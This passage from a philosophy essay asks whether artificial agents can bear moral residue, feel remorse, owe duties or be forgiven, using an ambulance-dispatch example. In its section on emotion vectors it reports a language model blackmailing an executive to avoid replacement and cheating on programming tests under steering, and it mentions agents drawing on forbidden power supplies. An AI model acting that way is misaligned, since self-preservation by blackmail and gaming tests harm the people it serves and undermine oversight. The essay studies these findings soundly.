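That duty lasts only as long as the facts behind it. At the next step the agent reads the facts again, and the rescue rule applies again if the swimmer is still in the water but not if the swimmer has drowned. The reasoning procedure carries forward only its rules and their ranking, so the agent keeps the general reason to rescue people but no record of the person it failed to rescue. The judge's correction doesn't supply that record, because it responds to mistakes, as technical regret does, and changes only how the agent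 will treat the next swimmer.

The agent's behaviour can still look like making amends. Dargasz allows that an agent might soundly decide to push someone off the bridge to save someone who is drowning. The person it pushed is then in the water too, so the agent must help them under the rescue rule. But it would have had the same duty to somebody who had slipped. Williams's lorry driver feels something that a bystander does not because he was the one who hit the child, and the bridge agent's stock of facts does not include that it was the one who pushed.

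A later version of the design changes the random draw. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a module that works out which kinds of action are morally permissible, a module that chooses among them, and a guard that blocks impermissible actions. In its example, a patient writes to an AI therapist that he is going to the park to hurt himself and asks it not to intervene. The therapist has a reason to report the danger and a reason to respect his wish, and its rules don't rank them. The moral module passes both options to the choosing module, which decides between them, perhaps by estimating how great the danger is and whether an intervention would work.

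Jahn and colleagues argue that reasons have an advantage over rigid rules because a stronger consideration can override a reason without eliminating it. This resembles Williams's view of defeated obligations, but the system keeps the general rule that a patient's wishes count. To keep this patient's overridden wish, it would need to store the case. The moral module can optionally output its justification, which would be a natural place to record the wish. The design is at an early stage, with two proof-of-concept implementations and a full evaluation to follow.

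### Whether dice can settle a dilemma

Some philosophers argue from genuine dilemmas that no computer can model moral deliberation. They say a person in such a dilemma cannot decide by rolling dice, because the situation is too serious and because her decision shows her fundamental attitudes. A utilitarian could roll dice, since she is indifferent between two options with equal expected utility. A digital computer is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step calculation, and it delivers an unambiguous result. These philosophers conclude that deliberation is not computable because a dilemma has no such result.

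This does not follow if "computable" has its mathematical sense. A problem is non-computable when every instance has a correct answer but no single procedure can find them all. The classic example is telling whether any given program will ever stop running. A genuine dilemma is different because it has no uniquely correct answer to find. A program can also output an unambiguous description of an unresolved conflict. The bridge agent's procedure does this when it derives two proper scenarios, and a program could report both to a person instead of picking one at random.

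The objection to dice is stronger, but it is about what the choice means, not whether a machine can calculate it. Many people think a lottery between two callers with equal claims is fair because it gives each the same chance. Many of the same people would be appalled if Sophie had tossed a coin to choose between her children, though others might think it the least terrible thing she could do.

A more specific fault of the bridge agent's lottery is that the agent draws lots whenever it lacks a ranking, whether the two duties are equally strong or nobody has yet taught it which is stronger. In Baum and colleagues' example, the judge already thinks that rescuing comes first, but the agent hasn't been taught this. A lottery is a reasonable response to a tie, but an agent that doesn't know which duty is stronger would do better to ask, if there is time.

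The draw also leaves the agent without a settled attitude. Sartre's student might come to see himself as a soldier or a devoted son because of what he decided, but the bridge agent draws again each time it meets the same conflict, unless a judge has corrected it. This supports the view that a serious choice should express something lasting about the person who makes it. However, a programmer could easily make the agent stick to its first choice, so the example shows a limitation of one design, not of computers in general.

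### Rescuers with a prior assignment

A program can protect a claim before anything permanently overrides it. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) tested this with simulated rescue vehicles. A user sends a vehicle to fetch one person, John, but on the way it comes within reach of another, Sheila. If the vehicle detoured to Sheila, it would be too late for John.

The researchers compared five designs on the same 1,000 randomly generated maps. Each map had 400 squares, five people in danger and five hazard zones that the vehicle had a duty to avoid. The vehicle could carry two people at a time and had 45 units of time to reach each person. The designs differed in whether they allowed detours, respected the hazard zones and protected the original assignment. The last column gives the share of assigned rescues that each design completed when driving through a hazard cost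 no extra time.

| Design | Makes detours to help others | Avoids hazards | Protects the assignment | Assigned rescues completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | no | no | no | 100% |
| Utilitarian | yes | no | no | 63.3% |
| Deontic | no | yes | no | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | yes | yes | no | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | yes | yes | yes | 81.1% |

The dutiful agent makes a detour only if it can still reach the assigned person in time. It completed 30 percentage points more of its assignments than the utilitarian-deontic agent, which also avoided hazards and made detours. It also rescued more people, 1.54 per mission compared with 1.36, so keeping its commitment to the assigned person did not reduce the number of people rescued on average. In a second set of runs, entering a hazard square took five extra units of time. The dutiful agent then completed 81.2% of its assignments, while the amoral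 agent completed only 72.6% because its short cuts through the hazards used up its time.

Some of this advantage may come from foresight rather than commitment. The agents that make detours score each detour by its effects up to the moment they pick up the extra person. A death subtracts 100 points, but the score leaves out John's death if his deadline passes after that moment. A utilitarian agent that looked further ahead might have protected John without any commitment to him. The dutiful agent also differs from the utilitarian-deontic design in making at most one extra rescue per mission. The experiment therefore shows that checking the assigned task before a detour helps, but not that commitment has a value of its own.

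In the dispatch case, a dutiful system might promise B the next ambulance and divert it only if it could still reach B in time. That would help B only while B is alive. The dutiful agent did not complete the assigned rescue in nearly a fifth of its missions, and its rules do not cover what it should do for that person afterwards.

### What to do once a duty has gone unmet

Logicians use the term *contrary-to-duty obligation* for what someone ought to do when a duty has gone unmet. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet is not full, ought to place an order. The researchers tested such an obligation in a simulated agent. They forced it to make a move that broke its main duty, then checked whether the follow-up obligation held in the resulting position.

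Agents that learn from punishment can easily miss obligations that apply only when a main duty is broken. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes an agent with three possible actions, *a*, *b* and *c*. It ought to do *a*, and if it does not do *a*, it ought to do *b*. The supervising software punishes *b* and *c* equally because both break the main duty, so the agent has no incentive to prefer *b*. If *a* is sending an ambulance, *b* is phoning the caller back and *c* is doing nothing, the agent would learn that phoning back is no better than doing nothing.

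The same paper suggests that when an agent's own actions have left it unable to obey every norm, designers might penalize all its remaining options by different amounts, including the best one. Technical regret, by contrast, is always zero for the best option. These self-inflicted conflicts are also the ones where people are most willing to say that remorse fits.

A program that keeps track of unmet duties also has to represent what happened to each one. In *Cancelling and overshadowing*, van der Torre and Tan (1995) distinguish an obligation that another obligation cancels from one that somebody has violated, which they call overshadowed. Their example in a later paper is a set of rules for holiday cottages. There should be no fence, but if the cottage is next to a cliff, there should be a white one. And if there is a fence, it should be white. Suppose a cottage has a white fence. If it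 is next to a cliff, the exception for cliffs cancels the rule against fences and the owner has done nothing wrong. If it isn't, the rule against fences is still in force and the owner has broken it, though they have followed the rule about colour.

A promise broken to prevent a disaster fits neither description. Van der Torre and Tan (2013) explain in *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* that it still holds as a prima facie obligation, Ross's term for a pro tanto obligation. B's claim in version 1 is like that promise, because A's claim outweighed it without removing it. If a neighbour had driven B to hospital before the ambulance was free, B would no longer have needed the ambulance and the claim would have ended. In version 3, B had the stronger claim and the service failed to meet it, which is closer to the case of the fence without a cliff.

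A dispatch system could keep the following entry for B after version 1.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | B needs an ambulance |
| Estimated strength | 35 points (25% chance of survival without an ambulance, 60% with one) |
| Overridden by | A's claim, 40 points, under the greatest-gain rule |
| Status | outweighed, not cancelled |
| Follow-up while B waits | phone B with the expected delay and medical advice; consider B first when an ambulance comes free |
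| Follow-up if B dies | explain the decision to B's family; check the estimate against the medical findings |
| Who owes the follow-up | the ambulance service |

The entry made that night would look the same in all three versions. In versions 2 and 3, the later check would raise B's claim to 50 points and show that the system had ranked the callers wrongly. In version 3, it could also lead to the faulty training records if somebody compared B's entry with those of other second-language callers.

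### Guilt as a variable

Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam of the Georgia Institute of Technology had already built a prototype that used a variable called guilt to change a robot's behaviour after a bad outcome. They presented it in *An ethical adaptor* (2009), with military robots as the example. Arkin had also considered remorse, compassion and shame before settling on guilt, according to a blog post by Moral Machines (2009).

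Barker writes in *Robotic Guilt* that the adaptor compared the destruction it expected from a weapon with the destruction that followed. If the difference was large enough, the guilt level crossed a threshold and the robot stopped using the weapon. According to an account posted by Blackman (2012), criticism from a human could also raise the guilt level, and the restrictions might be temporary.

The comparison between expected and actual destruction can miss harm in the same way as technical regret. If the software predicts that a strike will kill three bystanders and it does, the guilt level does not rise. Human criticism could make up for this, since a commander could raise the level after a justified but terrible strike. A similar variable might be useful in version 3. If ambulance crews kept finding second-language callers in a worse state than the system had predicted, the level could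 rise until the system handed those calls to a human dispatcher.

Arkin's group later considered robots outside the battlefield. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) extended the need for moral standards to robots that look after children or elderly people. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) described a project on how a robot could reconcile ethical frameworks that recommend different actions.

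More recent work has applied the idea to learning agents and language models. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) took data on how much worse people feel when their own choice harms a partner and turned that difference into a penalty for pairs of learning agents in a lottery game. These agents matched human choices more closely than agents with a fixed guilt penalty or none. The penalty shapes what the agents learn to prefer, so it can make them more careful without any record of who lost what.

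In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), language-model agents that ran short of power drew on a forbidden supply. In a version with simulated hormones, this raised a "cortisol" level that stood for guilt. One agent then said it felt immense guilt and invited the others to a discussion, and another tried to transfer some of its own power to them. These agents at least attempted restitution, which the adaptor did not. Their statements are weak evidence of any feeling, because a language model can easily write a guilty speech when its instructions link high cortisol to guilt. *From Apology to Action* (2026) treats apologies between such agents as possible "cheap talk", meaning messages that commit the sender to nothing. It proposes to judge them by whether the sender then cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by letting the other down.

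### The entry and the debt

The entry for B can change what the system does later. Sussman's point is that people who repeatedly lose out have a stronger claim next time, and a system can apply this only if it records who has lost. Suppose the service adds 3 points for each time it has passed over a waiting caller. C would gain 36 points from an ambulance and has already lost out twice, so C's total of 42 puts C ahead of a new caller who would gain 40. Measured in survival alone, this choice has a technical regret of 4 points. Training the system to minimise that regret would train it to stop making up for past losses.

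People can also use the entries to review and challenge decisions. An auditor could look for districts whose callers usually come second, or for a group of patients whose claims the system keeps underestimating. B's family could learn that the margin was 5 points and that the service used a greatest-gain rule, and dispute either. Jahn and colleagues' design accommodates such objections, because its human advisers correct it by naming the action it should have taken and the reason for it.

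A record can't be more accurate than the system that writes it. In version 3, the entry would give B's claim as 35 points when it was 50, and an explanation based on that entry would mislead the family. Reviewers therefore need evidence from outside the system, such as what the ambulance crew or the hospital found.

Even an accurate record does not show that the system itself owes anything, since an index card could hold the same fields. A bank's software lists what the bank owes its customers, but the software is not in debt to them. Nor does the debt depend on the record. If a disk failure erased B's entry, the service would still owe the family an explanation, and if a clerk created an entry for a caller who never rang, nobody would owe that caller anything.

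Jahn and colleagues treat their agents as if they were moral agents, without claiming that they are. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues leave open whether their agents' intentions are genuine or only functional. A program could owe B's family something only if it could have duties, and whether it can is a separate question from what it stores. The last line of B's entry names the ambulance service, and changing it to "the dispatch program" would not transfer the obligation to the program.

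## Whether an artificial agent can itself bear moral residue

Moral residue can be a feeling, an outstanding duty or a stain, and a machine would have to meet a different condition to bear each. The dispatch program could feel remorse only if it could feel anything at all, and it could owe B's family an explanation only if it could have duties. It could carry a stain only if it could fail morally, and perhaps only if it remained the same agent long enough for the failure to become part of its history.

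### A problem for a particular person

Sparrow doubts that machines could ever feel remorse. He starts from the philosopher Raimond Gaita's idea that a moral dilemma is always a problem for a particular person, and explains it with three stories about people who take advice.

Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident, and Adam has to decide about his treatment. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. If they don't, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Zack is a philosopher who spent his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, although he often put his own family first. Adam enters the details into an app that imitates a panel of ethics experts, does what it suggests, and sleeps well that night. In the other two stories, which are more ordinary,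 Brian uses an app to calculate the compound interest on a mortgage, and Charles, whose car makes a funny noise, follows the advice of an engineer at a garage a friend recommended.

Sparrow expects readers to find nothing wrong with what Brian and Charles do, but to conclude that Adam has hardly thought at all. A sum comes out the same whoever does it, so somebody else can do it for Brian. If the advice turns out to be bad, Brian and Charles can tell themselves that they chose sensibly on the information they had. Adam can't hand over his decision in the same way. If he later thinks it was wrong, his remorse will be about what he decided, and having used the best app available won't console him.

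Sparrow thinks that moral questions have right and wrong answers, because otherwise nobody would have a reason to struggle with them. But he also thinks that a person's character and history affect what counts as answering them well. For Gaita, thinking sentimentally or meanly about a dying father is itself a way of being wrong, not just a cause of mistakes. The source of moral advice matters for a similar reason. The same sentence about grief can be profound from someone who has lived through a loss and banal on a tea towel.

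Moral decisions often include questions that anyone could answer. Adam might ask the doctors how well his father is likely to recover, for example. The dispatch decision divides in the same way. Estimating that an ambulance would raise B's chance of survival by 35 points is like diagnosing the fault in Charles's car, and a program can do it if it is accurate enough. Deciding that the greatest gain should determine who waits is more like Adam's decision. In version 1, the people who adopted the rule made that decision before either caller rang.

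On Sparrow's view, the program's choice of A was not a decision *for the program*, because it makes no sense to suppose the program might feel remorse about it. Remorse would make sense only if guilt could blight the machine's life, forgiveness could transform it, and people could pity the machine for having become a wrongdoer. A human dispatcher who had sent the ambulance to the wrong caller might lose sleep, avoid B's street and eventually leave the job, while the program would keep answering calls at the same speed. Engineers could make it hand over some of its calls after a bad outcome, much as Ronald Arkin's guilt variable restricted a robot's weapons, but having less to do would not make the program worse off.

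### Telling real remorse from false

Sparrow also thinks that we can judge remorse to be genuine only if we can conceive of its being false, and that the human face and body make this distinction possible. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, he denies that we normally infer other people's feelings from their appearance. We see a friend's grief in her face, and we doubt it only for a special reason, such as that she is acting in a play. With a machine, we could never settle the doubt, because any further output would be open to it too. We could attribute remorse to a machine only if it had an expressive body and took part in daily life alongside us, and Sparrow suspects that it would then be unclear whether it was still a machine.

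Sparrow argues that machines have no life for guilt to affect, and that nobody could tell a machine's real remorse from an imitation. The second claim is about what people could know, so it does not support the first, which is about what machines are. A driver who causes a fatal crash that leaves him conscious but completely paralysed may be full of remorse that nobody can see. Sparrow could reply that the driver is human, and that we know how humans show remorse. That seems right, but it means that an individual can feel remorse without being able to express it.

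Sparrow would probably not accept such a sharp division. He says that if we cannot tell wise machines from foolish ones, neither word applies to them. He made a similar argument in an earlier paper, *The Turing Triage Test*. In its thought experiment, a hospital is losing power, and its senior medical officer has to choose which of two patients to keep alive. Later she has to choose between the surviving patient and the hospital's artificial intelligence, which is pleading for its existence. Sparrow proposes that machines will have the moral status of persons when the second choice is the same kind of dilemma as the first. He grants, for the sake of argument, that future machines will be self-conscious and have projects that matter to them, but concludes that they would still fail the test without expressive faces and bodies like ours. He thinks the concept of a person depends on responses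 such as remorse, grief and sympathy.

For Sparrow, more evidence about a machine's inner states would not be enough, because his claim is partly about what it means to treat something as a person. But human responses can be wrong in both directions. Slave owners often failed to recognise the grief of the people they enslaved, and many children grieve for a broken toy. Our responses therefore cannot settle by themselves which beings are capable of remorse. The argument about a life that guilt could blight does not depend on those responses in the same way, and it is convincing for the dispatch program. Its implications for a future machine with long-term projects and relationships are less clear.

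### Morality without remorse

In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, Gogoshin (2023) replies to Sparrow with a different version of Adam's story. An AI called Hal has spent so much time with Adam that it can predict most of his choices. Adam cannot decide about his father, and time is running out. He considers tossing a coin but finds that flippant. Hal offers to help, and Adam accepts because nobody else knows him as well. He understands that there is no perfect answer and that he will be responsible.

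Gogoshin expects readers not to criticise this Adam, and many probably won't. But the new story changes Adam as well as the machine. This Adam has thought hard about the decision and accepts that it is his, while Sparrow's Adam wanted to believe that the app had made it. We may therefore react differently because of Adam's seriousness, not because of anything about Hal. Gogoshin also acknowledges that Hal doesn't need any values of its own to work out what Adam values.

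More importantly, Gogoshin points out that most moral failures come from weakness of will, impulsiveness, selfishness or inattention, and that a machine might be better than a person at following its own advice. The thought of future guilt restrains people, and remorse punishes and reforms them when they have acted badly. Both may depend on empathy, but this might only be how morality works in humans. A machine might be able to notice what matters morally, and be motivated by it, without feeling remorse.

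This is a good reply to the claim that machines cannot be moral, but it gives up the idea that they would feel residue. Gogoshin's machine might check its estimates for second-language callers more carefully than any person would, yet feel nothing about B. Anyone who thinks something would be wrong with a Sophie who felt no guilt will probably think something is missing from this machine too.

### Whether valuing requires feeling

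Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, reaches a conclusion similar to Sparrow's by another route. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves in the same way, but has no experiences. A moral zombie gives to charity and protects the vulnerable, or betrays and insults people, without feeling anything about it. Véliz asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. Her argument has roughly these steps:

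1. A moral agent can act for moral reasons, which means caring about what makes an act right.
2. Caring about what happens to others requires some experience of what pleasure and pain are like.
3. Algorithms have no such experience.
4. So algorithms cannot act for moral reasons, and they are not moral agents.

Véliz gives the example of a robot that offers to carry somebody's heavy shopping. She says the person's aching arms are not a reason for the robot, because it has no desire to relieve them and no idea what aching arms feel like. It is following an instruction. A person who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour, because she knows what pain is like in general. Véliz thinks that for an AI that feels nothing, values could at most be items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their weight. This fairly describes how the dispatch program compares 40 points with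 35.

Véliz admits that she cannot prove the third step, but says she cannot prove that rocks feel nothing either, and she puts the burden of proof on those who think algorithms are sentient. Some of her supporting evidence is now out of date. She wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that algorithms cannot assess the goals people set for them. Language models now often change their answers in response to an argument and refuse some tasks on moral grounds, though this does not show that they feel anything. A system's ability to discuss and act on moral considerations is therefore no longer a good sign of whether it meets her requirement.

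The second step is also questionable. Véliz cites psychopaths as evidence that intelligence does not guarantee moral understanding, since some are highly intelligent but feel no remorse or sympathy. But psychopaths can feel pain and pleasure, so they are sentient by her definition. Their case suggests that moral agents need moral emotions, but it leaves open whether something without any experience could have states that function as those emotions do.

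Véliz considers the objection that a machine which behaved exactly like a moral agent would be one. She replies that its rules would only approximate morality. A rule against making people cry, for instance, would forbid vaccinating children until somebody added an exception. She also warns that calling algorithms moral agents would let the people behind them escape responsibility. That is a reason to be careful with the label, but not evidence that machines lack moral agency. Mogensen (2025) argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that a being could be autonomous, and have moral standing for that reason, even if nothing could be good or bad for it. If he is right, Véliz needs a further argument to show that autonomy requires feeling.

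### Emotion-like representations in language models

Researchers can now examine some of what happens inside a language model as well as what it writes. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for representations of emotions in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The team had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. After some further cleaning, this gave an *emotion vector* for each word, a pattern in the activations associated with that emotion.

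One language model has a vector for "guilty" that makes words such as "conscience", "shame" and "blamed" more likely. The vector also became active when a user wrote that they had gone to a party and forgotten their mother's birthday, although the message did not mention guilt. The guilt was the user's, so this shows that the model can represent guilt, which does not require it to have any guilt of its own.

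To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues added them to the model's activations as it ran, a method called steering. In one test, the model plays a company's email assistant and learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The team used an early version of the model because the final one too often recognised that it was being tested.

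| Steering | Share of runs in which the model blackmailed the executive |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Against "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Against "calm" | 66% |

The vectors also affected how often the model cheated. On seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, it cheated about 5% of the time when strongly steered against desperation and about 70% of the time when strongly steered towards it.

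These experiments give more evidence of something like scruples before an act than of remorse after it. When the team steered the model away from nervousness, it blackmailed more often and expressed fewer moral reservations, so something like unease may normally help to restrain it. In one programming task, the "desperate" vector became more active as the model's attempts failed and less active after it had cheated its way past the tests, which if anything looks like relief. The steering experiments that Sofroniew and colleagues describe in detail use emotions other than guilt, so they do not show whether more guilt would make the model confess or put things right.

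Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns *functional emotions* and say that the patterns do not imply subjective experience. Even setting experience aside, a functional state would need several more features to resemble remorse.

Remorse usually lasts, or at least comes back. The emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The team trained a separate detector to look for a speaker's lasting emotional state, using dialogues in which characters showed their feelings, hid them or talked about something else. Depending on the kind of dialogue, it picked the right one of fifteen emotions between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, which suggests that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. A model might still recover an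 earlier emotion by looking back at the text of the conversation.

Remorse is also about one's own acts. Sofroniew and colleagues found different patterns for the speaker's emotions and the listener's, but these patterns were not specific to Claude and worked the same way for two invented characters. The model can therefore distinguish a speaker's guilt from a listener's, but the study did not find a form of guilt specific to the model's own acts.

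Finally, whether remorse is fitting depends on whether the person did wrong. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) compares the emotion findings with published standards for deciding whether a model has a belief. One standard is that the supposed belief must affect what the model does, and steering provides good evidence that emotions meet it. Another is accuracy. Emotions are not true or false as beliefs are, so Zare suggests that the nearest equivalent is whether the emotion suits the situation. A test for remorse would therefore have to check whether a guilt-like state appeared after the model's own wrongs, and not after harms it had only read about. Zare also notes that the Anthropic study had not been peer reviewed.

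Such a test might follow the method of *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026), which breaks jealousy into psychological factors, then strengthens or weakens each one inside a model to measure its effect. It includes a factor about weekdays as a placebo, which should have no effect. Researchers could do the same for remorse, with separate factors for having caused the harm and for having done wrong. They would also have to show that the model uses the factors they find, because a model can contain information about an emotion without using it in a given judgment (*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, 2026).

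This research answers part of Sparrow's worry about knowledge. When the team steered the model towards desperation on a programming task, it cheated more often, but its written reasoning showed no desperation. The researchers knew about the state because they had produced it. If they could measure guilt in a similar way, they could tell whether an apology came from a guilt-like state or the model produced it only because apologies usually follow complaints. That would give "real" and "false" a meaning for machines that does not depend on a face. It would not show that the machine felt anything, or that guilt could blight its life. Comparisons with the human brain do not settle this either. *How emotions affect LLMs*, a comment from Stanford's Luo Lab, calls it debatable whether the emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in biological brains.

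### Training a model to respond to its mistakes

A chatbot's apology partly reflects its developer's choices. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, notes that models sometimes say they are sorry for a mistake, and explains that training pushes them to act like a character with human traits. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants this character to take ownership of its mistakes, care about their consequences and try to learn from them, but without excessive anxiety or self-punishment. Anthropic also says it wants to avoid training Claude to mask any internal states it may have.

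Anthropic asks a model to respond to its mistakes roughly as a good hospital would want a doctor to respond to an error. Most of this is practical, and a system could do much of it without feeling anything. Remorse is a *pained* recognition of having wronged somebody, and Anthropic's constitution discourages at least the more extreme forms of that pain. A model that followed the guidance perfectly might therefore explain what went wrong and try to fix it, but show little of the distress that people expect from someone who is sorry.

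Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after the training that turned it into an assistant, measuring its activations just before it began each answer. Training made vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" more active, and vectors such as "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. The shift was much the same for neutral questions as for emotionally difficult ones, with a correlation of 0.90. It therefore looks more like a change of temperament than a response to particular events, and moral residue has to be about something in particular, such as what happened to B.

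Suppose a model gives a user bad advice that costs her money, and is later told of the loss. The model would have something like residue if a guilt-like state appeared when it was told, returned when the user was mentioned again, and led it to offer help that it would not have offered for somebody else's mistake. The state should also weaken if the model was told that the advice had been sound after all. An apology that appeared whenever a user complained would be only an expression of guilt. The published results do not yet include such a test, and training makes one more necessary. A developer can reward calm or anguished apologies, and a tone that was rewarded is weak evidence of the state behind it.

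### Whether a machine can owe anything

An outstanding duty does not depend on how anyone feels, so a machine might bear one more easily than remorse, but only if it can have duties. In *Autonomised harming*, Eggert (2023) considers the possibility that self-driving cars and autonomous weapons can choose whom to harm without having any duties, which she calls *Agency Without Duties*. On most accounts, someone violates a right by breaching a duty, so if a car has no duties, it is hard to say how a pedestrian it kills could be the victim of a rights violation. One answer is that the designers or operators breached their duties. Eggert accepts that this may be true in many cases, but she asks what to say if a system acted so independently that nobody could trace the harm to a human breach.

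Eggert considers three possibilities. The first is that the pedestrian has just had bad luck, as if lightning had struck her. Eggert finds this inadequate because people have a right not to be harmed, and harming them should have moral consequences, such as a claim to compensation. The second comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson, who also drew the distinction between infringing and violating rights. Thomson held that something can violate a right without being a responsible agent. This would give the pedestrian a stronger claim to compensation, but critics object that a falling boulder is not subject to moral rules, so it cannot break them. Eggert suspects that the view would need a new category for machines, which could violate duties without being able to meaningfully fulfil them.

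The remaining possibility is to build machines that behave as if they had duties. Eggert compares such a machine to a person in a closed room who answers moral questions by looking them up in a rulebook. She thinks such a machine lacks *moral receptiveness*, the ability to recognise moral considerations, to reason about how they conflict, and to care about getting the answer right. She says a responsible agent finds it difficult to choose between conflicting values because the sacrifice is real. The dispatch program in version 1 gives B's claim the correct number and ranks it second, but does not treat B's loss as a sacrifice.

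If the program cannot have duties, it had none to B before the choice, and the choice could not make it owe B's family anything. Moral residue does not always require a breach of duty. The hiker who broke into the cabin did nothing wrong, but she owes the owner for his furniture. Tannenbaum, in *Moral Responsibility without Wrongdoing or Blame*, argues that a person can be morally responsible for harming someone, or for failing to help, even if what she did was neither wrong nor blameworthy. But Tannenbaum is writing about people who are already moral agents, and the hiker can come to owe money because she is the kind of being that can have debts.

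Companies complicate this, because they can owe money and explanations although they feel nothing. Véliz's argument about feeling therefore cannot by itself show that a machine could never owe anything. But a company acts through people who can understand a complaint and decide to put things right. Eggert doubts that we can learn much about machines from collective agency. A language model could already write to B's family and explain the decision clearly, but neither writing the letter nor storing B's entry would make the debt its own.

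In version 1, the ambulance service owes the family an explanation whether or not the program does. The program's lack of duties would matter more in the case that worries Eggert, where no person or organisation had an obligation that the outcome left unmet. An ambulance service that answers emergency calls does have such an obligation, however independently its software makes decisions.

### A stain without a character

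A machine could fail to meet one of Lisa Tessman's non-negotiable requirements only if the requirement applied to it, so a machine without duties could not bear moral residue. If a future machine did have duties, it might also need a continuing character to bear residue.

A moral failure does not seem to require an agent that persists. Somebody who did something terrible and died a minute later would still have done it. A moral stain does not depend on memory either, since a man who has forgotten a murder is still the man who committed it. But for the stain to remain, the agent who made the choice must still exist. Whether it does is usually obvious with people but often unclear with software. An ambulance service might run three copies of a dispatch program, restore one from a backup after a crash, and update them all the following week. If one copy sent the ambulance to the wrong caller,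 we could not determine from the software whether the failure belongs to that copy, to all three or to the updated version.

Zare offers an account of what would make past states belong to a single artificial agent. She argues that such an agent would need three things in order to have a character:

- a body, or something like one, that it has to keep in working order, so that events can be good or bad for it;
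- continuity over time, so that emotional episodes add up to a history;
- a model of itself that connects this history to lasting values.

Zare does not claim to have proved that no other design could work. Her conditions overlap with Sparrow's, because a being that met them would have something like a life for guilt to affect. But they do not include a human face, and researchers could test for them. She also points out that an agent could meet all three conditions, and so have a character, but still be organised around bad ends.

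Current language models do not clearly meet these conditions. Even the patterns that researchers use to study them can be unstable. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes steering that should have made a model more likely to answer yes to factual questions. For questions about chakras, the steering had opposite effects in an empty context and after a long conversation, though its effects were more consistent for questions about consciousness. A pattern that seems to show what a model values at the start of a conversation may therefore not show the same thing at the end.

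In version 3, the dispatch program did have one lasting trait, because it underrated second-language callers every time. We might call that prejudice in a human dispatcher, but nobody thinks worse of a thermometer's character because it always reads two degrees too low. If engineers retrained the program on better records, its estimates for these callers would improve, but it would not have come to see that it had treated B unfairly.

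## What forgiveness is and whether a trade-off can be forgiven

After B's death, B's sister might say that she forgives whoever sent the ambulance to A. Whether that would make sense is hard to settle even for a human, so suppose for now that a human dispatcher made the choice in all three versions of the dispatch case, using the same rule and figures. If it wouldn't be fitting for anyone to forgive the dispatcher, it wouldn't be fitting to forgive a program for the same choice either.

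### A wrong, a wrongdoer and a victim

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness* describes the standard case as a relation between a wrong, the person who did it and the person who suffered it. So if a woman says only that she has forgiven her brother, her listeners will wonder what he did. By forgiving him she moves on, but she still thinks he acted wrongly and had no good excuse. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness* (2020) similarly describes a forgiver as giving up or overcoming blame that she could justifiably have kept.

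Responses other than forgiveness can also end a grievance, or seem to. In version 3, the service underrated B because of a fault it could have found. Any of the following could happen without B's sister, an indirect victim of that wrong, having forgiven anybody.

| Response | What happens | Why it is not forgiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying | She decides that A should have had the ambulance after all | She no longer thinks there was a wrong |
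| Excusing | She decides that nobody could have found the fault | She no longer thinks anyone is to blame |
| Condoning | She knows the service was at fault but lets it pass without objecting | She tolerates the wrong |
| Pardoning | A minister cancels the service's fine | An official lifts a penalty, whatever the victim thinks |
| Forgetting | Over the years she stops remembering what the service did | She has not settled anything about the wrong |
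| Renewed reliance | She rings the same number in her next emergency | She may need an ambulance and still resent the service |

Justifying and excusing are easy to confuse with forgiving because they also end anger. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a stranger in a crowded market deliberately treads on your foot, and you are angry until you realise he was quietly warning you about a pickpocket. Your anger ends because you learn that he did you no wrong, not because you forgive him. Excuses can also be partial. If the service had some reason to rely on its records, but not enough, B's sister might excuse part of the fault and forgive the rest.

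The line between forgiving and condoning is less clear. If condoning means believing the act was acceptable, nobody can forgive and condone the same act. But if it means failing to resist a wrong strongly enough, a person could do both by forgiving too readily.

Renewed reliance is especially weak evidence of forgiveness when a system is automated, because people often have no alternative to it. A frightened victim can make peace with someone she still resents. Similarly, a second-language caller who knows about the fault in version 3 may ring again because there is only one ambulance service, so the service could learn little from call volumes about whether anyone had forgiven it.

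### What changes when someone forgives

Philosophers disagree about what a forgiver has to do. Gubler (2022), in *Recent Work in Forgiveness*, finds no standard definition of forgiveness, but reports that most scholars think it ends some kind of ill feeling. The usual candidate is resentment, the anger a victim feels towards someone who has shown her too little goodwill.

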